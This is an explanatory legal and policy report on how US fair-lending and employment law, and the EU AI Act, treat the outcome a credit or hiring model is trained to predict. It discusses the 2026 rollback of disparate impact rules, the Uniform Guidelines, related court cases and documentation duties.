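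The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers ordinary machine-learning models but not generative AI or AI agents. The OCC said in April that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on how banks use AI.

### Whether another target can be a less discriminatory alternative

Fair lending law has offered a more direct way to challenge a lender's choice of target. Under disparate impact theory, a lender cannot justify a practice by business need if a *less discriminatory alternative* would meet that need about as well.

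In credit scoring, the search for less discriminatory alternatives has traditionally concentrated on inputs. One question in the OCC's 1997 bulletin is whether a bank could substitute a "comparably predictive variable" with a less discriminatory result. Under the bulletin, the OCC will consider a variable justified if it is statistically related to loan performance and has an understandable relationship to creditworthiness. This test takes the measure of loan performance as given, so an examiner who follows it will ask whether an input predicts bad loans but has no reason to ask how the bank decided which loans were bad.

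But the general theory does not limit alternatives to changes in inputs. In the invented example of two groups, the 90-day definition makes group B look riskier than group A, while a definition based on loans that borrowers never bring up to date does not. A critic could propose the second definition as an alternative. Whether it qualifies depends on how the lender describes its need. If the need is to predict 90-day lateness, no other target will do as well, but if the need is to limit losses, the second definition could do as well or better.

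The two sides would also have to agree on how to compare the models. A model trained on 90-day lateness will usually predict that outcome better, so comparing AUROCs on it favors the existing target. A fairer method would be to have each model select the same number of past applicants, then compare the lender's dollar losses and the gap in approvals. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when they compared three health models on costs and illness.

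The lender could reasonably reply that late payments are expensive even when borrowers catch up, because it has to pursue the borrowers and borrow money in the meantime. Permanent failures are also rarer and take longer to appear, so a model trained on them has fewer and older examples. The lender could test both points with its own records, which would be more useful than claiming that 90 days is the industry standard.

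Narrowing the gap in approval rates does not always help the disadvantaged group. If its members tend to carry larger balances, a lender that predicts profit could approve more of them, but they would also pay more interest. A reviewer would therefore need to compare loan terms and borrowers' outcomes as well as approval rates.

#### The independent monitor at Upstart

The best-documented search for less discriminatory alternatives is probably the one involving Upstart, the online lender, which uses machine learning to evaluate applicants for personal loans, largely on behalf of banks. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart's use of information about education as an input could penalize people who had attended historically Black colleges. Later that year Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that a civil rights law firm,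 Relman Colfax, would act as an independent monitor.

Relman Colfax published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It tested whether any of the inputs to Upstart's model acted as a close proxy for race, compared results for different groups, and looked for versions of the model with smaller disparities. It found no close proxies, but found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants. In the end, the monitor and Upstart disagreed over whether the company should adopt a less discriminatory model, and in particular over how to judge a small loss of accuracy.

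The monitor does not appear to have tested a different target. Its alternatives were other ways to predict repayment, so the dispute over accuracy was about how well the models predicted an outcome Upstart had already chosen. This was a reasonable place to start, since the parties were originally concerned about inputs. But even a cooperative lender and an experienced civil rights firm, after more than three years of work together, had not determined whether another definition of a bad loan would have reduced the gap.

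### The end of the effects test

For decades, Regulation B recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test". Definitions of default are usually neutral and not meant to exclude a group, so the effects test was the most plausible way to challenge one under ECOA.

The CFPB published a rule on April 22, 2026, that removed the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21. Regulation B now states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts lenders' programs for disadvantaged groups.

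The change follows Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025. According to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), the order directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, on the principle that equal treatment guarantees "equality of opportunity, not outcomes". The order cannot change statutes or Supreme Court decisions.

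#### The dispute over what Congress meant

The CFPB bases its case for removing disparate impact from Regulation B mainly on the wording of ECOA. According to *CFPB finalizes rule to eliminate disparate impact from Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Winthrop, the agency points out that the Supreme Court has not held that every antidiscrimination law allows disparate impact claims. The Court has accepted them in employment and housing, relying on statutory phrases that refer to the effects of a practice. ECOA prohibits discrimination against an applicant but has no such phrase.

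Opponents reply that Congress intended the effects test to apply anyway. The old Regulation B stated that ECOA's legislative history showed an intention to apply the test, as the Supreme Court had developed it for employment, to lenders' decisions about creditworthiness. That history is fairly direct evidence of what some legislators wanted, but today's Supreme Court generally gives more weight to a statute's text.

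Critics also object to how the CFPB made the rule. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most opposing the rule, and adopted it as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB finalizes major Regulation B overhaul*. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports the complaint that the agency, by its own admission, often lacked the data to estimate the rule's costs and benefits.

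Two groups of plaintiffs have sued. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the first case in federal court in Washington, DC, in May. The Alliance's co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, companies that help lenders detect and reduce discrimination in their models. Their involvement suggests that much of the testing for alternatives depended on the threat of liability, since lenders have less reason to buy such testing when a regulator says unequal effects are lawful.

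The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will file written arguments until January 12, 2027. It expects the loser to appeal and says the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second case in Massachusetts on October 29. Rouzer (2026) writes in a press release about the case, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. If the comparison is sound, it is evidence that lenders treat similar applicants differently. But it relies on the credit score as a fair measure of risk, so it cannot reveal a problem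 with the outcome the score predicts.

#### What lenders still have to justify

Intentional discrimination remains illegal under ECOA, so a lender would break the law by choosing a default definition because it would exclude a racial group, though someone would have to prove the motive. Private plaintiffs can still argue that ECOA also covers unequal effects. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

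A court ruling against the new Regulation B might not help some applicants, because ECOA protects lenders that act in good faith in line with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender that relied on the new Regulation B in late 2026 could use this defense against claims about that period.

Mortgage lenders must also comply with the Fair Housing Act. In 2015 the Supreme Court confirmed that this law allows disparate impact claims, but set limits to prevent abusive ones (Nixon Peabody, *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations*, 2026). In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its own regulations on such claims, and it does not appear to have issued a final rule. HUD says courts should decide how the claims work, but does not call them invalid (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD proposes to rescind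 Fair Housing Act disparate impact regulations*, 2026).

A mortgage lender could therefore have to defend a 60-day or 90-day definition of default in court, with or without HUD's regulations. A credit card company using the same definition would face no equivalent federal claim if the CFPB's reading of ECOA prevails. Before suing, a mortgage applicant would have to find out what the definition was, and the FDIC notes that the details of credit bureau scores are mostly confidential.

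State law fills some of the gap for other loans. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted rules that recognize disparate impact under its antidiscrimination statute, including in lending. In Massachusetts, the student lender Earnest agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle the attorney general's allegations about its lending practices, including its use of an automated underwriting model. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had penalized Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college. That rate was an input, but calculating it also required someone to define default.

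## How employment guidelines and courts have judged the measure of job performance

US employers have had written federal guidance on choosing a target since at least 1970, when the EEOC issued guidelines on employment tests. Under the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which replaced them in 1978, an employer whose hiring test disadvantages a group is expected to explain why it chose its measure of job performance and how it kept that measure free of bias. Regulation B has no requirement this specific for lenders. In June 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines' validation requirements are unconstitutional, and the EEOC plans to rescind them.

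### How psychologists validate a test

Industrial psychologists validate a selection test by checking whether people who score well on it also do the job well. In a predictive study, the employer tests applicants, hires some of them and measures their performance later. In a concurrent study, the employer tests existing employees and compares their scores with their current performance. The result is usually a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when scores and performance are unrelated and 1 when performance rises in a straight line with scores.

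The criterion measure, which stands for performance in these studies, can omit part of the job (*criterion deficiency*) or include something that isn't part of the job (*criterion contamination*). Suppose a call center measures its staff by calls handled per hour. This measure is deficient because it leaves out whether the caller's problem was solved. It is also contaminated because people on the night shift receive fewer calls, however good they are. If most of the night staff belong to one ethnic group, the contamination becomes label bias against that group.

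A high correlation with a poor criterion says surprisingly little about the job. Let *r*₁ be the test's correlation with the criterion and *r*₂ the criterion's correlation with true performance. The test's correlation with true performance can then be anywhere in the range

*r*₁*r*₂ ± √((1 − *r*₁²)(1 − *r*₂²)).

If *r*₁ is 0.5 and *r*₂ is 0.3, the correlation between the test and true performance could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.98. Even if both are 0.7, the test could be unrelated to true performance. The extremes are unlikely in practice, but only evidence about the job itself can rule them out.

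Psychologists often adjust a correlation upward to allow for errors in the criterion, dividing it by the square root of the criterion's reliability. For supervisors' ratings, reliability is roughly how well two supervisors agree about the same people. A correlation of 0.25 with ratings whose reliability is 0.5 becomes 0.35. The adjustment is reasonable if the supervisors' errors are random and independent. But a prejudice they share makes their ratings agree, so the formula counts it as part of true performance.

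### When an employer must justify its criterion

Whether an employer must validate a test depends on the test's effects. Under the guidelines, the EEOC and the other agencies generally consider a test to have an adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, the ratio is 70%, and the employer should have evidence that the test is valid. At 85%, the agencies would not usually ask for that evidence. They also look mainly at the whole hiring process, so they may not examine a test that disadvantages a group if later stages make up the difference.

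Under the guidelines, an employer doesn't have to defend a poor choice of target unless it produces a gap by race, sex or ethnicity. The guidelines don't cover age or disability discrimination.

Title VII sets the burdens in court, in the three steps described earlier. The worker must prove a disparate impact, the employer must then defend the practice as job related, and the worker can reply with a less discriminatory alternative. The guidelines explain how an employer can meet its burden at the second step. They are not a statute, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the case that established disparate impact liability, the Supreme Court said that an earlier version issued by the EEOC deserved "great deference".

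### What the guidelines say about choosing a criterion

Under Section 14B(2), employers should review the job and find measures that represent important duties, behaviors or results. They should also write the instructions for supervisors' ratings carefully. The section describes a measure's relevance and freedom from bias as "of particular concern" when groups differ significantly in measured performance. For anyone training a model on ratings, a large gap between groups is a reason to examine the ratings before treating the gap as a fact about the workers.

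Section 14B(3) lists measures that an employer can use without a full analysis of the job: production rate, error rate, tardiness, absenteeism and length of service. The employer must still show that the measure matters in its workplace. An employer can also use a standardized rating of overall performance if a study of the job shows that the rating is appropriate.

Under the same section, test scores should not influence the judgments that later serve as the criterion, because this would contaminate it. If managers can see a model's score for each new employee, they may rate the high scorers more generously. A developer who then tests the model against those ratings will overestimate its validity, and one who retrains the model on them will carry the first version's predictions into the next version.

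Some of the statistical advice also concerns the target. The usual standard is that the correlation between test scores and job performance would arise by chance no more than one time in 20. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of 0.02 meets that standard, although the test accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. Section 14B(6) therefore calls for close review when a large study finds a weak correlation and the test has a large adverse impact. To guard against deficiency, it also calls for close review when an employer relies solely on one test that relates to only one of many job duties.

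Section 14B(7) warns against studying many criteria and relying on the few that correlate with the test. An employer that compared a useless test with 20 criteria unrelated to one another would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one significant correlation. The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed ran a similar risk when they considered several outcomes and kept one that their model could predict.

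#### The written reasons in section 15B

Section 15B lists what a report on a criterion study should contain. If information marked "essential" is missing, the agencies consider the report incomplete unless the employer can show that it was unavailable or irrelevant. Four of the essential items concern the criterion:

- the employer's reasons for selecting the criterion, with references to the evidence it considered
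- a full description of every criterion on which it collected data, and of how it recorded and scored each one
- the rating forms and instructions, if supervisors supplied the ratings
- the steps it took to remove factors that would unfairly change any group's scores

Some measures of job performance, such as length of service, don't need a full job analysis, but the employer must report its basis for choosing them. The employer should also keep records of the rating each supervisor gave each person, so an investigator could check whether one supervisor accounts for a group's low scores.

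Of the requirements described so far, these come closest to a review of the target itself. A reviewer would learn from such a report what the employer considered, what it chose and why. FDA's rule requiring a "clinically justified" ground truth covers only sepsis software, while the guidelines cover tests for any job.

The guidelines also apply to software bought from a vendor. An employer can rely on the vendor's validity study, but must explain why the criterion in that study is relevant to its own job. Promotional literature, testimonials and a test's name do not count as evidence of validity. A product called a "job success score" would therefore need a validity study that defines success.

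The guidelines are weaker on fairness. Under section 14B(8), a test is unfair when one group scores lower and the difference is not reflected in a measure of job performance. If supervisors underrate the same group, their ratings will reflect the difference and the test will look fair. An employer would have to catch the problem earlier, when examining the ratings under section 14B(2).

### The vague rankings at Albemarle's paper mill

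In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validity study largely because of its labels. Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, where Black employees had long been confined to lower-paid jobs. It required applicants for skilled work to pass two general ability tests. Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist to show that the tests were job related. He spent half a day at the mill and designed a concurrent study, which plant officials carried out without his supervision.

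The study covered 105 employees, only four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors, who did not know the test scores, compared each employee with the others in the group and decided who did the better job "irrespective of the job that they were actually doing, but in their respective jobs". The psychologist averaged the two supervisors' rankings and correlated them with the test scores.

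The instruction asked supervisors to compare people doing different work but did not define better performance. One supervisor might have rewarded speed and another obedience or a good safety record. The Court wrote that it had no way of knowing which criteria the supervisors had considered, whether they had all considered the same ones, or whether any of them had applied a stable set. Nobody could therefore tell whether the rankings reflected the company's legitimate interest in people's ability to do particular jobs.

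The company had to prove that its tests were job related, and it could not do so with supervisors' rankings based on undefined criteria. The Court therefore did not need to find that the supervisors were prejudiced. The same objection would apply to a modern model that predicted those rankings accurately.

The study had other faults. Its correlations were significant for some groups of jobs and not for others. Most of the jobs were near the top of their career ladders, and the workers studied were experienced and nearly all white, while the applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. The ruling shows that judges can recognize a vague criterion, but it does not establish that a vague criterion is always enough to invalidate a study, because the Court might have rejected this one for its other faults alone.

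Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but warned that if courts applied the EEOC's guidelines too rigidly, employers might have to choose between an extremely expensive study and hiring by quota. The Justice Department made a similar argument 51 years later.

### Police training as a stand-in for police work

A year later the Court was more lenient. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned Test 21, a written test of verbal ability that applicants to the Washington, DC, police had to pass before entering a 17-week training program. Black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. The case is best known for the Court's holding that unequal effects alone do not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The Court also considered whether the test was job related under the civil service rules that applied to the police.

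The evidence linked scores on Test 21 to results in the training program, but it had not established that either predicted performance as a police officer. The court of appeals considered this evidence inadequate. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a relationship with training could be enough, whether or not the test also predicted job performance. Civil Service Commission regulations and expert testimony supported that view, and the Court thought it the more sensible reading of the job-relatedness requirement. The Court also thought that recruits obviously needed some verbal skill to follow the course.

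This is a good argument if the purpose is to choose people who can complete the training. A department can't use a recruit who never graduates. Training results are also available within months, and because every recruit takes the same examinations, the results aren't as vague as Albemarle's rankings.

Justice William Brennan, in dissent, objected that people with good verbal skills tend to do well on any written examination. An employer could give applicants a verbal test, give another at the end of a course, and cite the correlation between them as evidence that the first test was valid. In terms of the correlation range above, the study measured *r*₁ but not *r*₂. Brennan would have required the department to show that the training examinations either measured skills used in police work or predicted performance in it.

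The guidelines that federal agencies adopted two years later are closer to Brennan's position than to the majority's. Employers can use training success as a criterion, but under section 14B(3) they should show that the training is relevant, either by comparing its content with the important parts of the job or by showing that training results are related to job performance. Under the same section, written tests used as criteria will be closely reviewed.

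The two rulings are easy to reconcile. In *Washington v. Davis*, everyone knew the criterion and could argue about whether it was good enough, whereas in *Albemarle* nobody knew what the supervisors had measured. The Court required employers to have an identifiable criterion but gave them considerable freedom in choosing one.

### Appeals courts on ratings and arrests

In *Brito v. Zia Company* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit treated supervisors' performance ratings as a selection test that the employer had to validate. The company, a contractor at Los Alamos, New Mexico, had used the ratings to decide whom to lay off, and workers with Spanish surnames lost their jobs disproportionately. The company could not validate the ratings because they rested on supervisors' general judgments and not on recorded quality or quantity of work. An employer that trains a hiring model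 on similar ratings relies on the kind of rating that the court rejected as a test, and treats it as the correct measure of job performance.

*Lanning v. SEPTA* involved a more objective criterion. SEPTA, the Philadelphia area's transit authority, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, and far fewer women than men could do it. SEPTA's experts found that officers with greater aerobic fitness made more arrests and received more commendations. In 1999 the Third Circuit ruled that this kind of evidence was not enough to justify the cutoff, because showing that fitter officers make more arrests does not show how fit an officer has to be. SEPTA had also praised and promoted officers who failed its fitness standards, which suggests that it valued much in them that the run did not measure.

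The court told the trial judge to ask whether the cutoff measured the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. In 2002 it upheld the run after considering how people performed against SEPTA's standards for particular physical tasks. Between 70% and 90% of those who passed the run met the standards, compared with 5% to 20% of those who failed. SEPTA won with the same test by relying on a different measure of success. A judge could still have asked whether those standards reflected what transit police usually do, and one judge on the panel dissented.

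### Targets that hiring models use

Machine-learning developers choose from much the same criteria as the psychologists who designed these studies. The guidelines apply to any procedure an employer uses to make hiring decisions, including a model's score, and each common target would be open to a different objection under them.

| Target | Main problem | What the employer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
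| Whether recruiters advanced or hired past applicants | Records an opinion formed before the person did any work | That recruiters' choices reflect later job performance |
| Supervisor's rating | May include favoritism or prejudice, and may omit work that the supervisor doesn't see | A study of the job, clear instructions to raters, and checks for bias |
| Length of service | Depends on pay, managers and outside offers as well as the worker | Why staying matters in this job, and that departures don't reflect unfair treatment |
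| Sales or output | Depends on territory, shift or equipment, and may omit quality | That conditions were comparable, or that it adjusted for them |

Past hiring decisions are the hardest of these measures to defend. Section 14B(3) calls for criteria that represent work behavior or results, and a recruiter's decision is neither. A model that predicts such decisions may save recruiters time, but a high AUROC shows only that its predictions agree with their decisions. An employer that wants to use the model would need a separate study linking the model's scores to performance after hiring.

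Length of service is an easier target to justify, because it is on the guidelines' list and replacing staff is expensive. Suppose a company hires 100 men and 100 women. Within a year, 20 of the men and 35 of the women leave, 15 of the women because a manager harasses them. A model trained on these records may give lower scores to applicants who resemble the women, even though the labels correctly record who left. If the company investigated the difference, as section 14B(2) calls for, it would find that the manager's harassment caused it.

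Most of these targets also have selective labels, since nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. Psychologists have a standard correction, which uses the correlation between scores and performance among those hired to estimate the correlation among all applicants. If the correlation among hires is 0.25, and applicants' scores are 1.5 times as spread out as hires' scores, the corrected figure is about 0.36. But the formula assumes that scores and performance are related in the same way among rejected applicants. The guidelines ask employers to describe such adjustments and to report the uncorrected figure too.

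#### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and that all of them rejected him. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed him to pursue disparate impact claims on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed his age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

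One of Mobley's allegations comes close to challenging a model's target. He says a Workday tool observes which candidates an employer favors and recommends fewer of the kinds the employer has disfavored. If this is true, the employer's past choices serve as the labels and have all the problems listed in the first row of the table. Workday denies that its products discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

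The judge considered whether Workday could be liable and whether the applicants had enough in common to proceed together, but neither ruling determined what the tools predict. To challenge the criterion, Mobley's lawyers would need to find out what outcomes Workday used to train and test each tool.

Even then, the court might decide the age claim without much attention to the criterion, because an employer can defend a practice under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to prove than business necessity. In *Harper v. Sirius XM Radio*, filed in Michigan in 2025, a Black applicant objects largely to inputs that might stand in for race, such as zip codes and colleges. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a machine-learning hiring model predicts the right thing.

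### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

The federal government had largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims before it disowned the guidelines. After Executive Order 14281, the EEOC decided to stop investigating such complaints. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's interpretation of the law was constitutional. The Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, answered on June 9, 2026, that it was not.

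The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the Constitution and Title VII guarantee equal treatment, not equal outcomes. Nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so the Office reasons that if unequal effects can lead to liability, employers will be tempted to adjust their decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. It adds that the government cannot pressure private companies to discriminate in ways that would be illegal for the government itself. The Office's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that this violated Title VII.

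The Office reads disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination, and sets three limits. It does not conclude that Title VII must be struck down.

- **Business necessity.** An employer need show only that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid purpose. Tests and similar requirements are "presumptively job-related".
- **Causation.** The worker must prove that the particular practice, and not some outside factor, caused the disparity.
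- **Alternatives.** The worker must prove that another practice would be just as effective, including in cost, and have less impact. If its effectiveness is open to reasonable debate, the employer wins.

The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the guidelines' validation rules because they demand much more than this. It counts 34 essential items for a criterion study and says that ordinary employers cannot understand them. One of its examples of excessive detail is section 15B(5), the paragraph on defining and recording the target, which requires a "full description of all criteria on which data were collected".

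If courts accepted this reading, few workers could challenge an employer's choice of target. The Office says employers should have wide latitude to define their business goals, and most targets are plausibly connected to one. A company could say it wants people who stay, and would not need evidence that length of service matters in the job. It could even argue that imitating experienced recruiters is a rational way to hire. Courts could hardly keep applying the Third Circuit's requirement in *Lanning* that employers measure minimum qualifications.

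The complaint about cost is fair, because a proper criterion study takes expertise, time and enough employees to produce a meaningful correlation. But the guidelines let employers with 100 or fewer workers keep simplified records, and they excuse employers from studies that are not technically feasible. The records required on the criterion are also among the least technical. A company that has trained a model has already chosen its labels, and writing down its reasons costs little compared with collecting the data.

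The constitutional argument is also stronger against measuring adverse impact than against justifying a target. An employer has to count applicants by race to discover an adverse impact, and the Office is right that this could influence the employer's decisions. But an employer can explain why its call center measures calls per hour without favoring anyone. A government that accepted the Office's concern could still ask every employer using a model to state and justify its target, whatever the model's effects on different groups.

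#### The former officials' reply

On July 1 a group of former EEOC leaders, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, called the opinion legally flawed, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They said that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that refers to effects. They also said the Office relied on Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined, and neglected how the majority had reconciled the law's two kinds of claim. The Office's other main authority, *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), concerned race-based congressional districts.

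The former officials' strongest objection is to the presumption that tests are job related. Congress wrote in 1991 that the employer must "demonstrate" job-relatedness, and a presumption in the employer's favor does not fit that word well. The Supreme Court also did not presume that the general ability tests in *Griggs* and *Albemarle* were job related. The Office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. But the trial court had found no discriminatory intent, and the Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway.

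The current Supreme Court may still prefer the Office's reading, particularly after *Callais*, which narrowed liability for discriminatory results under the Voting Rights Act. Until the Court takes a case, employers have two incompatible accounts of what they must prove.

The former officials also call disparate impact protections "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems, and argue that the Office's reading would let companies use screening tools without validating them against the job. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, had already criticized the agency's new enforcement plan because AI hiring tools can contain biases, Epstein Becker Green reports. Their concern is reasonable, although the old system did not prevent unvalidated tools either, because it required evidence only after someone had found an adverse impact, and applicants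 rarely have the data to find one.

### What the agencies have changed so far

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for hiring federal employees, acted first on the Uniform Guidelines. Its interim rule removes references to them from federal personnel regulations. OPM says that federal hiring practices must still be job related, professionally developed and based on sound analysis of the job. However, the regulations would no longer point agencies to detailed instructions for choosing and documenting a criterion. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the rule took effect on July 31, 2026, and predicts that it will have limited practical effect on private employers.

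As of early December 2026, the EEOC does not appear to have issued its own rescission. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the agency's agenda lists a final rule to rescind the guidelines and a separate proposal to end the related recordkeeping requirements. Law360 reported that the plan went to the White House for review. Some headlines about the EEOC rescinding decades-old guidance refer to a different document, on voluntary affirmative action, which the agency voted to withdraw on June 30.

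Rescinding the guidelines would have a drawback for employers. Title VII's disparate impact provisions would stay in force, but employers would no longer have a document that sets out what evidence the agencies accept. An employer would have to rely on court rulings and professional standards to argue that its study was good enough.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says that the opinion makes it harder for companies to decide whether to keep testing hiring tools for unintentional bias. A company that stops testing may avoid creating evidence that the government could use to accuse it of considering race. But it would be less likely to notice that its labels penalize one group, and would have less to show a judge if an applicant sued.

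### What the law still requires

An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. Djuric (2026), in *US federal*, warns that it cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, an employment lawyer noted in June that the guidelines remained in the federal regulations and that courts continued to cite them. Even if the guidelines were rescinded, judges could still rely on *Albemarle*, which the EEOC cannot repeal.

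A rejected applicant can therefore still sue under Title VII, and if the applicant proved a disparate impact, the employer would still have to show that its model is job related. The applicant would have to prove that impact without the EEOC's help, and would usually need expert analysis of data that only the employer or its vendor holds. The opinion expressly excludes age discrimination claims, so it does not directly affect the age claims in *Mobley*, which have advanced furthest.

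Some states have their own rules. New Jersey's 2025 regulations on disparate impact cover employment as well as lending. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. California's regulations on automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025, and its employment regulations have long adopted the Uniform Guidelines by reference. An employer hiring in California may therefore still have to explain why it chose its criterion, even after the federal agencies have stopped asking.

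## Whether disclosure and audit laws require the target to be stated

Under California's employment rules, an employer generally has to defend its criterion only after someone shows that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. Several other laws require organizations that make or use certain models to produce documents or undergo audits, whether or not anyone has complained. Most of these laws do not require a regulator to approve the model. Their rationale is that a company will take more care if it has to record facts about its model, and that outsiders can then check those facts. Whether these requirements help with a badly chosen target depends on which facts the company has to record.

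### What the EU AI Act asks developers to write down

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest documentation rules to "high-risk" systems, which include software that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness, screens job applicants or helps decide promotions and dismissals. Medical software is also high-risk if EU device law requires an independent assessor to check it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The high-risk category also includes software that prices life and health insurance, but not car or home insurance.

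Article 10 of the Act requires a developer's data practices to address its assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent", according to the European Commission's *Article 10* page. This comes close to requiring an argument for construct validity. A developer that trained a hiring model on supervisors' ratings would have to record its assumption that the ratings represent job performance. Article 10 also covers design choices, possible biases and the suitability of the data.

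The Act's standards for data depend on the system's *intended purpose*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this term is broad enough to include what the developer claims in its sales materials. A vendor that advertises its product as a way to find high performers would therefore have trouble convincing an authority that it only meant to predict which applicants recruiters like. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is a broader test than accuracy on a set of labels.

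The developer must put much of this in a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include:

- what the system is "designed to optimise for"
- the key design choices, with their rationale and assumptions
- the labeling procedures, where relevant
- why the performance metrics are appropriate

An honest and complete file should therefore reveal the target and the reasons for it. But Annex IV never uses the term "target variable", and a developer could truthfully describe what a hiring model optimizes for without stating its target. "It minimizes log loss" describes the mathematical error that the software reduces during training, and "it finds the most suitable candidates" describes the construct. The developer would state the target only by giving an answer such as "it predicts whether a recruiter invited the applicant to an interview".

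Annex IV covers trade-offs only in the technical solutions that the developer adopted to comply with the Act. It does not require the developer to compare targets, train a second model on another outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, or list the outcomes it rejected. The Uniform Guidelines are stricter on this point because they call for employers to describe every criterion on which they collected data.

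#### Spain's reading of Article 10

Early official advice from Spain gives the target little attention. AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from the country's AI supervisory agency, links the item about what data are supposed to measure to a step called "information requirements", in which the developer decides what information the system needs. The guide's example is an insulin pump that needs a patient's blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, all of which are inputs. The guide does not discuss which outcome would show that the pump's dose was right.

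Another example in the guide does involve a target. A company wants a model to help it decide whom to promote, so it needs a label showing whether each past employee should have been promoted. The company's data scientists agree on criteria with the human resources department, then assign the label based on the same characteristics that the model will use as inputs. The model would then learn to repeat the data scientists' judgments. AESIA does not suggest checking the labels against how people performed after promotion.

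AESIA also lists common sources of bias, such as unrepresentative samples, missing data and the prejudices of people who assign labels. The list does not include a target that differs from the construct. Elsewhere, the guide describes promotion records from 1900 to 2000, in which nearly all the successful candidates were men, as unbalanced but not incorrect. That is right if the label means "was promoted", but if it means "should have been promoted", as in the guide's own example, the records are wrong about every woman the company unfairly passed over.

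The guide covers only Article 10. AESIA may deal with the question about optimization elsewhere, and it plans to update its advice. More detailed European standards are late, but they could eventually settle how much a developer must say about its target.

#### Who checks the file

Under the EU AI Act, developers of credit and hiring systems check their own files, a procedure called "internal control". The European Commission's *Article 43* page confirms that it involves no outside assessor. A bank could choose an unsuitable target, write a weak justification for it and approve the result itself. National authorities can ask for the file later, but they would need a reason to pick that bank.

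Medical software gets more scrutiny because independent assessors called *notified bodies* already review it under EU device law, and the AI Act adds requirements to that review. The assessors examine the technical file under parts of the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, so someone other than the developer would read the statement of what the system is meant to optimize. They could ask for more evidence if that statement were vague, much as an FDA reviewer can ask about a reference standard.

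The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, could weaken this review. It directs the European Commission to specify, by August 2, 2027, which of the Act's requirements can be limited for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Article 10 is among the requirements it can limit. If the Commission decides that medical device law already covers data adequately, developers may not have to record what their data are supposed to measure.

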